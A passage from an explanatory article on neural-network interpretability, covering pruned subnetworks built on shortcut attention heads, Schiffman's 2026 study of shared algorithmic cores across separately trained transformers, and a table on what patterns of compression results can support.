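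The shortcut fails on pairs like "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". Subnetworks with 70% of the components deleted still scored 74–76% on ordinary examples but failed almost completely on tricky ones. Those with 50% deleted all came within about 3 percentage points of the full model on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on one kind of tricky example ranged from 4% to 50%.

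Deleting the shortcut heads made the full model less careful rather than more. Deleting one of them lowered accuracy on swapped subjects and objects from 86.7% to 45.4%. Deleting three together lowered it to 3.6%, while accuracy on ordinary examples fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. The more careful behaviour evidently builds on the shortcut heads, much as multiplication can build on an adder.

The heuristic core is therefore a set of components that many subnetworks share, but it isn't a minimal mechanism for the task. The nine heads alone don't handle the tricky examples, and the searches always kept the MLP layers as well. On ordinary examples, the smallest adequate subnetwork stayed about the same size throughout training. When the researchers included tricky examples, it grew sharply as the model began to get them right. They found no subnetwork with more than 30% of its components deleted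 that handled the tricky examples as well as the full model. They also worked only with frozen weights, so a retrained network might not need these heads.

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) instead looks for agreement between separately trained networks. The method finds directions along which the activations vary a lot and strongly affect the output. A small set of directions counts as a core if it is sufficient and necessary for the task.

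Schiffman first trained three small transformers to predict sequences made from four symbols, in which each symbol depended only on the one before. The networks' weights had almost nothing in common, but each network had a three-dimensional core within its 64 dimensions. These cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, so comparing weights or directions would not have shown that the networks were similar. After a change of coordinates, however, the cores' activations matched with a correlation of about 0.99, and the rules Schiffman fitted to the cores matched the rule that had generated the sequences.

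In each of six language models from four families, a single direction controlled whether the model preferred singular or plural verbs. Its values for the same prompts were positively correlated between models, at 0.62 to 0.94 across families. Schiffman found this direction using a single score, the preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was", which makes a one-dimensional result more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Steering the direction also affected verbs that were not part of the score.

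Another of Schiffman's experiments suggests that a function can resist removal because the network has spare copies of it. Three transformers learned addition modulo 53, which they can do by rotating a point around a circle at any of 26 speeds, and one speed is enough. When training continued with a penalty on large weights, the networks spread the work over more speeds, and their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The number of dimensions that sufficed for the task stayed about the same, but the number that had to be removed before the task failed rose sharply. Someone who measured only the second number would conclude that the function had become larger, when the network had only gained redundancy.

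Engineers can define a core more precisely for linear systems. They can use a standard theory to find the smallest system with a given behaviour, and all systems of that size with that behaviour are the same apart from a change of coordinates. The two-neuron network is the smallest such system for its behaviour because a linear network with one neuron cannot output two independent numbers. Schiffman's method uses ideas from this theory, but it does not prove that a core is the smallest possible for networks with nonlinear steps.

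### What each pattern of results supports

The table below assumes that the experiments use the same test inputs and tolerance. "Fails" means only that the search or training run found no small version that works.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it supports | Rival explanation left open |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-weight compression fails and retrained compression succeeds | A small network can perform the function, so the obstacle is how the original network arranged it among these components. | A better mask search might have found a small frozen subset. The retrained network may also have learned a new mechanism, so its success doesn't show that the old one was compact. |
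| Both fail | The function may need a large network, at least with this architecture. This does not show that it has no parts. | A small solution may exist that training can't find, as with long parities learned without easier examples. The test may also include more abilities than the experimenters intended. |
| Results differ by decomposition | At least some of the apparent indivisibility is an artefact of the decomposition. | The more successful decomposition may have had more freedom to choose its pieces, or may imitate the network less faithfully. The difference could also come from a weaker search in one of them. |
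| Results agree across methods and seeds | The size or structure probably reflects the task and the training data more than one network or one search. | The methods may share a bias, such as looking only for heads or linear directions. Networks with similar training may also share a habit that the function doesn't require. |
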